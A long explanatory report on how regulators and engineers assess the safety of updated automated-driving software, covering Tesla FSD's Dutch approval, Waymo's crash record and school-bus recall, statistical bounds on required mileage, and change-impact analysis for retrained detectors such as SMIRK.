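RDW approved FSD on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists the evidence. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and testing on tracks and public roads took more than 3,000 hours, some of it in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km that Tesla's test cars had driven with FSD in Europe, which it compared with data from recent Teslas without FSD. It checked how Tesla had collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics.

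RDW's own tests are probably the most valuable evidence, because they could target particular hazards, but it hasn't published the results. Tesla's collision record in Europe is weaker evidence. The company reports no collisions caused by FSD in about 994,000 miles of European testing. At the rates it gives for customers driving newer Teslas by hand in Europe, the expected number over that distance is only 0.25 major collisions and 0.8 minor ones. Tesla's test drivers also covered almost two million miles by hand in Europe without a collision, so the FSD test record may be due as much to the drivers as to the software.

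By mid-June, ordinary drivers had driven nearly 40,000 equipped cars about 24 million km in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". Hand-driven Teslas in Europe would have had about four major collisions over that distance, so none would be encouraging. But RDW doesn't define a relevant incident or say how many of those kilometres were driven by FSD. It has changed Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, and by late November it had not needed to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

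Much of the safety case depends on the driver. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), calls active monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's "primary means of risk management". But the driver's job has changed, because an FSD driver may have to reach for a turning wheel before correcting a mistake, while someone with hands already on the wheel can correct it at once. Traficom was concerned about sudden errors on slippery roads and at higher speeds, where the software can act faster than a person can respond. Tesla's one-in-14 failure rate at stop signs came from trained drivers who were expecting trouble, so a regulator can't infer from it how often customers would catch the same mistakes after months of uneventful driving.

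### Objections to the data

ETSC sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for public evidence that FSD improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping technology that EU law already requires, and cited American research that had found no convincing evidence of such a benefit from assisted driving. It also asked how hands-off driving affects reaction times, how the monitoring system treats a driver holding a phone, and how RDW had dealt with the American investigations of red-light running and poor visibility.

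In June Reuters reported that Tesla had given safety statistics from its own publications to RDW. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticized the figures. Some called them misleading marketing, according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026).

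The safety benefit in Tesla's Article 39 case depends heavily on which hand-driven Teslas FSD is compared with. In North America, FSD had 71% to 90% fewer major collisions per mile than hand-driven Teslas, mostly early models, that lacked features such as emergency braking, and 40% to 69% fewer than newer hand-driven Teslas. Tesla also compared American FSD with newer Teslas driven by hand in Europe. FSD's rate was 43% lower on major through roads and 16% lower on busy urban roads, but not significantly different on motorways or local streets. The European comparison probably understates FSD's benefit, because European roads have lower collision rates than American ones.

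None of these comparisons fully accounts for when people choose to use FSD. Tesla separates the results by type of road, but concedes that it can't control for weather, darkness, traffic or the difficulty of the situation across its fleet. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, the collisions they have then count against manual driving.

RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had validated the data and done its own extensive testing. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, accepted that people could doubt Tesla's safety claim but said the claim had played no part in RDW's assessment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). He refused to pause or reopen the approval.

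This answers the charge that RDW relied on marketing, but outsiders still can't judge what it relied on instead. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information and that it can't always release details. It had promised Tesla to keep its reasoning confidential, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. RDW's public conclusion has also become more modest. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe". The later wording is closer to what Article 39 requires.

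RDW also says that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, because they differ in software and functions. If so, neither the American investigations nor the nearly two billion miles that Americans drove with FSD in 2025 are direct evidence about the safety of the European version. The case for it has to rest on the much smaller European record and RDW's unpublished tests. A regulator could reasonably use the investigations as a list of hazards to test for while giving the American collision rates little weight, since a single well-documented failure can justify a test even when the rates don't apply to the European version.

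### A lower speed cap and a retrained network

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, RDW approved changes Tesla had requested. Drivers could previously let FSD exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. The maximum is now 10%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. Other speed-related functions are now off by default, and FSD has a new name in Europe, Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW decided that the existing approval didn't need amending. The Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026) states that RDW found the changes would not harm how the system works or drives and would have no unexpected effects.

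The speed cap is easy to assess by comparing the old and new maximum speeds. Where the car detects a limit of 50 km/h, a driver could previously let it reach 75 km/h and can now let it reach only 55 km/h. The car could already drive at every speed the new cap allows, so the earlier tests still apply as long as the network stays the same.

The smaller margin can leave a car driving too slowly when it misreads a speed limit, a problem that Traficom said the large margin was partly meant to remedy. If the true limit is 80 km/h and the car reads 50, the old setting let it travel at up to 75 km/h, while the new one holds it to 55 unless the driver takes over. A slow car in fast traffic is also a hazard. Drivers could already choose a margin of 10% or less, so this hazard existed before the change, but it is now likely to be more common. RDW could estimate the increase from Tesla's records of which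 settings drivers used.

Comparing two numbers can't reveal what retraining the network has changed. The new version could be better at stop signs and worse at roundabouts, even though the settings screen might look identical. Testing can reveal such changes, but only with enough tests of the right kind. In Tesla's European trials, FSD failed about 1.1% of roundabout tests. Suppose an authority ran 1,000 new tests, spread evenly over the 24 types of situation that Tesla lists. About 42 would involve roundabouts. The old version would fail 0.4 of them on average, and a version twice as bad would fail 0.9. In either case, the authority would most likely see no failures or one, so it couldn't tell the versions apart.

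Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that Tesla must continue to assess how software updates affect the Article 39 exemptions, but they set no threshold for when a retrained model needs new tests. Monthly reports would help to catch a common fault, but only after customers had encountered it on the road.

### The European vote

The lower cap also met a political need. According to 凤凰网, Sweden, France and Croatia had questioned the large speed margin, and Germany had made the 10% cap and a new name its conditions for supporting EU-wide approval. By early November, ten EU countries had approved the system, and RDW told the other nine about the changes. Finland recognised the approval on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

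When other countries recognise the Dutch approval, the software spreads faster than supervision of it. In July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval. RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there. ETSC argues that crashes involving such systems need independent investigation with public findings, as in aviation, because a software fault affects every car running the same version.

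EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 member states that together have 65% of the EU's population. Officials had expected a vote in October, but the committee had not voted by early December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives December 15 as a possible date. If the committee approves, the Commission will have to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology without applying for an exemption.

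## Waymo's software releases and the value of past mileage

RDW treats the American and European versions of FSD as different systems, so it gives little weight to miles driven with one as evidence about the other. The same problem arises when a company keeps updating its software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, using a long series of software releases. The latest release, which carries passengers today, has driven only a small part of that distance. Whether the earlier miles count in its favour depends on how much the software has changed and what the miles are being used to prove.

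### The crash record

Waymo (2026) published its latest comparison with human drivers on September 24, 2026. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
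| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row works out at about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it has to file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas, leaving out freeways. It weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. It makes no such correction for crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and Waymo can't adjust it for time of day. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

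Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. The study depended on Waymo's cooperation because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The study is good independent evidence, but when the results came out in July 2026, even the newest miles were more than 18 months old, and Waymo had almost certainly replaced the software that drove them.

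Waymo acknowledges that most of its own research pools every driverless mile to date. It says it does this because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions, and because researchers studying emergency braking also group several manufacturers' systems together. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total, which is true. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology, so it drove more than 60% of the total in the following year.

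Pooling data across releases is a sensible way to tell whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it can easily miss a bad release. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, and drove 10 million miles before anyone noticed, the pooled rate would rise only to 0.69. The published reduction would still round to 82%.

Waymo describes the crash comparison as a retrospective check and uses a separate review to decide whether a release is safe enough to deploy.

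### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe that review, which they carry out at Waymo. It has twelve criteria. Several concern the engineering work, such as whether the engineers have analysed the hazards, tested every requirement and dealt with known bugs. Others concern how the candidate release drives, and four of the twelve matter most here:

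- For collision avoidance, Waymo runs the software through conflicts that another road user starts, and compares the results with a benchmark such as a model of an alert, unimpaired human driver.
- For predicted collision risk, it estimates crashes per million miles at each level of severity, and compares them with human rates and with earlier releases.
- For the rules of the road, it sets pass marks on groups of scenarios and, for the rules it considers most important, targets such as a success rate per encounter.
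- For field safety, it monitors cars in service and can suspend all or part of the service.

The review uses tests of the candidate itself and driving by previously approved versions, provided they "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". How much Waymo relies on that earlier driving can depend on how much the software has changed. This amounts to a change impact analysis of the operating record. Favarò and colleagues give no rule for when an old version stops being relevant and leave out the numerical targets, so an outsider can follow the method but can't check a particular decision.

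The people in charge of each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board decides whether to release the software and on what terms. It can start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, or give more of the mileage to cities where Waymo has more experience. These limits reduce the harm if the prediction is wrong, and they can expose a very bad release. Over the first 500,000 miles, a release as dangerous as human drivers would average 1.9 injury crashes, compared with 0.3 at Waymo's usual rate. But that distance is too short to show that a release is 20% worse than the last one.

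Waymo's safety case is mostly about this process. In it, a separate team argues that each release will be acceptably safe if Waymo applies its methods consistently. This kind of case doesn't go out of date with every update, because the process stays much the same. But it depends heavily on whether the process catches bad releases. In June 2025, Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) offered the approach to the rest of the industry as "a concrete, proven model", and on August 20 Waymo released software that it later recalled.

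### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm while children get on and off, and other drivers have to stop. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was doing this. NHTSA learned of it from a media report and opened an investigation, PE25013, on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* estimates that the investigation covers 2,000 vehicles.

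Texas officials counted at least 19 more illegal passes in Austin after the school year started. In one, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo had been releasing software updates to fix the problem, but the Austin school district wrote in a letter quoted by Government Technology that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

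Waymo told NHTSA on December 10 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* defines the faulty software as everything from the August 20 driverless release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. Waymo had already repaired every affected car with new software by November 17, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

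The violations continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the last car got it, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). Another passed a bus on a special-needs route two days later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order a company to change anything, opened its own investigation that month. By then the school district had counted about two dozen incidents (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

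The November software may not have been at fault in all of these violations, because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help with a confusing scene, and a wrong answer from a person could also lead to a violation. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and intends to make recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so early 2027 at the soonest. He had already concluded that the recall had not completely fixed the problem.

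Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the incidents involved a collision, and said that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right. School Bus Fleet notes that Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year and that people committed the vast majority, but people also do the vast majority of the driving. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. Waymo's own criteria call for this kind of per-encounter rate.

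Because none of the two dozen illegal passes caused a collision, they also had no effect on the crash figures, and someone watching only those figures would have missed the problem.

If the fault began with the August 20 release, it was a regression, and the 100 million miles Waymo had driven by July did not protect against it. But school terms also start in August, so an older fault might have gone unnoticed over the summer. Waymo could find out which happened by running the earlier software on recordings of the same buses.

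It takes many more encounters without a violation to show that a repair worked than to feel reassured. Suppose the faulty software wrongly passed one stopped school bus in 50, and the update changed nothing. There would still be a 36% chance of no violations in the next 50 encounters. Engineers would need 149 in a row without a violation to rule out the old failure rate with 95% confidence. They can run these encounters in simulation or on a test track before the release, which avoids exposing children to the risk on the road.

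Waymo's other recalls in 2026 also concerned conditions that make up little or none of the published record. One followed an incident on April 20, when an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). Another covers driving at speed through freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*), and the crash comparison leaves out freeways.

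### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a car has a fixed chance p of a given kind of failure in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce n failure-free miles less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars in 2016, when American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe.

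Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that figure, but the calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout and that no deaths occur. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, and reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

The requirement is much smaller for more common kinds of crash. Waymo averaged roughly 3.5 million miles a week from July 2025 to June 2026, which gives the following times for a single release used by the whole fleet.

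| Human rate to beat | Miles needed with no such event | Time at 3.5 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3.77 injury crashes per million miles | 0.8 million | 2 days |
| 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles | 1.9 million | 4 days |
| 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles | 14 million | 4 weeks |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 18 months |

Waymo's cars have some injury and airbag crashes, so the first two rows are minimums. Even so, a week of driving would normally be enough to show that a release has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo could therefore publish these results by release, or at least by quarter, without losing much certainty. Its argument for pooling is much stronger for deaths, because a release would have to stay unchanged for 18 months before its death rate could be assessed separately. The software covered by the school-bus recall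 was current for 11 weeks.

Like Tesla's confidence interval for stop signs, these figures assume that failures are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected what an assessor could claim.

### What a new version can inherit

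If a release can't be driven far enough to establish its own fatality rate, the evidence has to come from earlier releases. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much an earlier system's record can support confidence in its replacement. Their typical case is a reactor's protection system that engineers replace with a new one built to the same requirements. They measure reliability as the probability that the system fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. For a robotaxi, a demand might be coming upon a stopped school bus.

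Say that the old system's failure probability is known to be p, and that an assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse. A cautious assessor considers the worst that these two beliefs allow. If the new system is no worse, which has probability c, its failure probability could still be as high as p. If it is worse, which has probability 1 − c, nothing limits how much worse, so it might fail every time. The worst-case expected value is then

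c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c.

With p = 0.0001 and c = 0.95, this comes to 0.0501. The old system's record contributes 0.0001 of that, and the 5% doubt contributes the rest. A better record would hardly help, since even a perfect old system would leave the worst case at 0.05. To bring the worst case down to 0.001, the assessor would need to be 99.91% sure that the new system was no worse.

Hardly anyone believes a worse release would fail on every demand, and a few tests can rule that out. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The new system's worst-case expected failure probability is 0.11 before testing, 0.005 after it passes 10 tests, and 0.00104 after it passes 1,000.

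After that the figure barely moves, and it never goes below 0.001 however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system is probably better than 0.001. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old system was much better than that. For example, adding a 50% belief that the old system had no faults lets the figure fall to 0.000037 after 10,000 passed tests.

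Borrowing can save a lot of testing or none, depending on c. Littlewood and colleagues compare their results with the number of tests required by a standard calculation that ignores the old system. When the assessor has a full picture of the old system and is certain that the new one is no worse, 100,000 passed tests can support a claim that would otherwise require about 175,000. At 90% confidence, a different claim requires 100,000 tests, compared with about 40,000 under the standard calculation. A cautious assessor with that much doubt would do better to ignore the old system when testing the new one.

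### A shortcut that looks cautious

An assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one might save effort by applying their beliefs about the old system unchanged to the new one, then updating them with test results. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be too optimistic, even though it seems to err on the safe side because the new system may well be better.

Suppose the old system's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.00001. The new system is the same in the good case, but in the bad case the engineers have reduced the probability from 0.01 to 0.001. The new system is therefore certainly no worse than the old one. It then passes 1,000 tests.

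| | Reusing beliefs about the old system | Correct beliefs about the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability in the bad case | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Chance of passing 1,000 tests in the bad case | 0.004% | 37% |
| Chance of passing 1,000 tests in the good case | 99% | 99% |
| Probability of the bad case after the tests | 0.004% | 27% |
| Expected failure probability after the tests | 0.00001 | 0.00028 |

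The correct figure is about 27 times higher. A system that fails once in 100 demands would average ten failures in 1,000 tests, so a run with no failures practically rules it out. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands would average one failure, and more than a third of the time it would have none. By improving the bad case, the engineers made it harder for the tests to detect. An assessor who reuses the old beliefs credits the tests with ruling out the 1-in-100 system, which the engineers had already eliminated, and never considers the 1-in-1,000 system that replaced it as the bad case.

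The shortcut is conservative only at first. Before any tests, it predicts a failure probability of 0.005, ten times the correct value. The two predictions cross after about 310 passed tests, and from then on the shortcut's prediction is too low. An assessor who checks only at the start would conclude that the shortcut is safe to use.

I chose a stark example with only two possibilities, and the gap is usually smaller.

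In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, which uses a smoother range of possibilities, the correct figure after 100,000 passed tests is about three times the shortcut's figure.

The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had a good record on a rocket with a gentler flight path, and Waymo takes its software to new cities. Miles driven in Phoenix support a claim about Atlanta only to the extent that Waymo can show Atlanta's streets are no harder to drive.

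### The case for counting old miles

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, nearly rules out evidence from old versions, since it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this too strict. They argue that a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to decide how much less relevant it has become.

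They describe several grounds for believing that a new version is no worse. One of the strongest is that the only change is an added independent monitor. If the monitor can only trigger the safe action, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. Fixing a known fault is a weaker ground, because fixes sometimes introduce new faults. It is weaker still for a learned component, because retraining to fix one fault can change behaviour everywhere else.

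A shared development process is another reason to pool. If the same teams, tools and reviews have produced a long run of good releases, the next one is probably good too. But the sample here consists of releases, so each release counts only once, even if it has driven millions of miles. Suppose Waymo could show that each of its last 50 releases was no worse than the one before. By the 3/n rule, as many as 6% of its releases could still be worse, so the run would support a c of about 0.94. That is close to the value of c in the example above, where the doubt outweighed everything else until testing began, so a long run of good releases can't replace tests of the new one.

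Simulation lets Waymo use old miles for those tests. Its cars record what they encounter, and engineers can run a new release through the same scenes to see what it would have done. Waymo's predicted collision rates already combine real collisions and near misses with simulated versions of them. A mile driven by an old version then serves as a test case for the new one, even if the two behave differently, and the assessor doesn't need a value of c to use it.

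Replay has its own limits. Once the new software brakes earlier or takes a different lane, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would have reacted. The simulator has to predict their reactions, and engineers have to check those predictions against real traffic. Engineers also have to replay more than collisions and near misses, because a regression is a new failure in a situation the old software handled well. To find one, they need to include ordinary successes, such as the many times an earlier release stopped for a school bus and waited.

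## Retraining a pedestrian detector and tracing the effect on its safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, software that brakes automatically for pedestrians in an emergency on country roads. SMIRK comes from a Swedish research project and runs only in a driving simulator. Its code, images and safety argument are all public, so anyone can trace what a hypothetical change to one part would affect. Waymo and Tesla build much larger systems but publish too little of their safety cases for an outsider to do this.

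### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar detects objects ahead. If the car would reach one in under 4 seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the supposed pedestrian resembles the training images. It has learned to compress and rebuild such images, and it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake. Finally, SMIRK checks the detection against a few hand-written rules, for instance that the pedestrian isn't floating in the air.

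The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for learned components. Its six stages cover, in order, scope, safety requirements, data, training, testing and installation in the vehicle, and together involve 34 documents, datasets and other items. The team adapted many of its requirements from earlier work by Gauerhof on pedestrian crossings. Engineers who had not helped develop the detector tested it on images its developers had never used.

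| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone made too many false detections, so the safety case also depends on a second network, the anomaly detector. But the anomaly detector also rejected some pedestrians, adding 2,762 missed detections. Of these, 2,546 were images of the same simulated construction worker. The training images showed nobody in work clothes, which probably explains why the network treated him as an anomaly.

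### Extending SMIRK to village streets

SMIRK's safety case covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Suppose the team wants to add village streets, with parked cars and several people in view, and retrains the detector on images of these streets.

The operating area is part of what Kelly and McDermid call context, so changing it puts every claim underneath in doubt. Some data requirements need new wording, such as the one that limits each image to one pedestrian. The requirement that images match the operating area can keep its wording, but the existing datasets no longer satisfy it. Their 4,928 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian are all on country roads, so the team needs village scenes for training, the developers' own tests and the independent tests.

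Every result in the table was measured with the old weights, so the team has to measure them all again. It also has to reset the confidence level at which the detector reports a pedestrian, because the developers chose 0.448 to keep the old network's false detections within the limit on the development data. The anomaly detector needs retraining too. Otherwise, it might reject the new detector's correct detection of a woman pushing a pram.

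For the braking claims, the team had run 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 m ahead. In a village, people step out from between parked cars, so short distances will be more common. A better detector can't prevent these collisions, because the old one already reacted at once. The team would need new scenarios and probably a lower maximum speed.

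The change also affects code that is not retrained. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting that object, whatever later frames show. Borg and colleagues could adopt this rule because no scene contains more than one object. In a village, unless the software can tell objects apart, it might reject a traffic cone and then ignore a child who walks in front of the cone.

Retraining also changes the detector's weights, which affect how often it misses the same person in successive frames. SMIRK's safety case limits these repeated misses, but its table of links between data and requirements lists that limit as unrelated to the data requirements. An engineer who starts from the changed data and follows the table will therefore never reach the limit. The safety case needs a link from the trained model to every result measured on it, as well as links from the data.

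### Tools for finding the affected parts

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that automates part of this tracing. The method focuses on arguments that a component's data are sufficient. Given a change in the input space (the range of situations the component may encounter), it identifies the effects on datasets and performance requirements and recommends how safety engineers should respond. If an engineer added groups of pedestrians to SMIRK's operating area, a tool of this kind could flag the one-person data requirement and the datasets that contain no groups. Cârlan and colleagues built the method into FASTEN, a safety engineering tool, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

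*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes making the evidence checkable by computer. Engineers tag the parts of the safety argument and express each piece of evidence as a number to measure or a logical formula. After a change, they query the argument to find the evidence that is no longer valid. The paper's example is a camera-based emergency braking system for a factory vehicle. For SMIRK, the query might retrieve all evidence tagged "one pedestrian", or all results measured on the old weights.

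Formulas could also catch mistakes unrelated to a change. SMIRK's written requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The test report instead uses a 3% limit and lists the measured 2.3% as a pass. If the team had turned the written requirement into a formula and checked the results against it, they would have found that the detector failed.

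Both methods work only if someone has recorded the connections. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes understanding how safety documents relate to the operating environment as a precondition for managing changes to that environment. A query would find SMIRK's rule about rejected objects only if an engineer had tagged the rule as depending on the scene containing one object. Borg and colleagues recorded that dependency, but many teams wouldn't.

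Neither demonstration included a measured success rate. A fair test would make a set of known changes to a safety case, have experts list everything affected, and count how many of those items the tool found and how many false alarms it raised. Without such a test, these tools are reasonable aids for an engineer, but their output is poor evidence that a change has no other effects.

### How far the effects of a new detector spread

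*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) argues that engineers can replace a detector and keep most of the safety case. It calculates the probability of a crash caused by the detector's mistakes from three factors: how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the detector then makes a dangerous series of mistakes, and how often such a series ends in a crash. A new detector directly changes only the error rates measured on single frames. Engineers measure those again on the same test data, and a computer can recalculate the rest.

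Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a laser-based detector and driving data from Karlsruhe. Braking to a stop takes up to 55 frames. The tracking software loses a car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more frames without braking can make a crash unavoidable, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times. In ordinary scenes it missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, or 6.7% after allowing for sampling error. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of 14 or more is

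Σ (k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) × 0.067^k × 0.933^(55 − k) ≈ 0.0000115,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This is about 1 in 87,000. For a new detector with a miss rate of 10%, the same formula gives about 1 in 1,200, so a modest loss of accuracy on single frames can matter a great deal. After adding crowded scenes, for which they had only 67 test frames, Salay and colleagues put the overall probability at about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

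The weak point is the assumption that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every frame. Suppose it always misses one stopped car in 1,000. The probability of a dangerous series of misses is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the overall estimate, but the miss rate on single frames rises by only about 0.1 percentage points.

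In SMIRK's results, misses cluster. The detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrian images within 80 m. If the misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. Retraining could make this clustering worse while lowering the average miss rate, so engineers should check both the formula that connects single-frame misses to crashes and its inputs.

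Salay and colleagues note that the frequency of difficult conditions can vary with geography. About 4% of the scenes in their data were crowded. If that rose to 30% in a busier town, the estimated probability of a dangerous series would be about six times higher with the same detector. Their argument also applies to a new detector in the same operating area.

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, the York researchers who developed AMLAS, write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that current practice would require a full new assessment and a new safety case after any retraining, because nobody can predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model. They consider this too costly and propose making the effort proportionate to the change.

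The process starts before release, when engineers go through the safety case for assumptions that could become false and build monitors to check them. For example, if a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. When a monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to change the model, people assess the effect on the safety case. They may restrict how the system operates instead of retraining the model. If they do retrain it, they can keep large parts of the network fixed and redo only some of the AMLAS activities.

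Picardi and colleagues report no trial of the process and acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained model. Layers that are frozen during retraining process an old image exactly as before, but the retrained layers can still change the network's answer. The team would therefore have to repeat the tests on country roads even if it had frozen most of SMIRK's detector.

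Those tests are quick to repeat. SMIRK took a median of 22 milliseconds per image, so processing all 208,884 images in the independent test would take about 77 minutes. Collecting new images, analysing hazards and reviewing requirements take more work. By a rough count, adding more country-road images and retraining would affect about 14 of SMIRK's 34 AMLAS items, mostly data records, test results and the arguments that use them. Adding villages would require people to recheck nearly everything except the six standard argument templates.

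The two positions therefore differ less than they appear to. Salay and colleagues are mostly right about retraining for the same roads, as long as engineers check for clustered misses. For a new operating area, the team needs something close to York's full assessment. In both cases, the team should rerun every automated test and save effort only on document review.

Repeated retraining also makes the test data less useful as evidence. Suppose the team responds to the rejected construction worker by adding him to the training images. SMIRK will probably recognise him afterwards, but his pictures will no longer show how it handles someone whose clothes were not in the training data. The simulator's catalogue supplied only eight pedestrians for all three datasets, so the team would soon run out of unfamiliar people. Scores on the same test files would improve, but they would be weaker evidence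 of how SMIRK handles pedestrians it was not trained on.

### Reusing mathematical proofs

Tests cover a finite number of images, but for some networks a program called a verifier can prove a claim about infinitely many, such as that small changes to the brightness of a particular image's pixels never change the network's answer. The proof depends on the network's weights, so retraining invalidates it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* notes that new kinds of input can also invalidate earlier results for driving software, and considers how to transfer those results to the changed problem.

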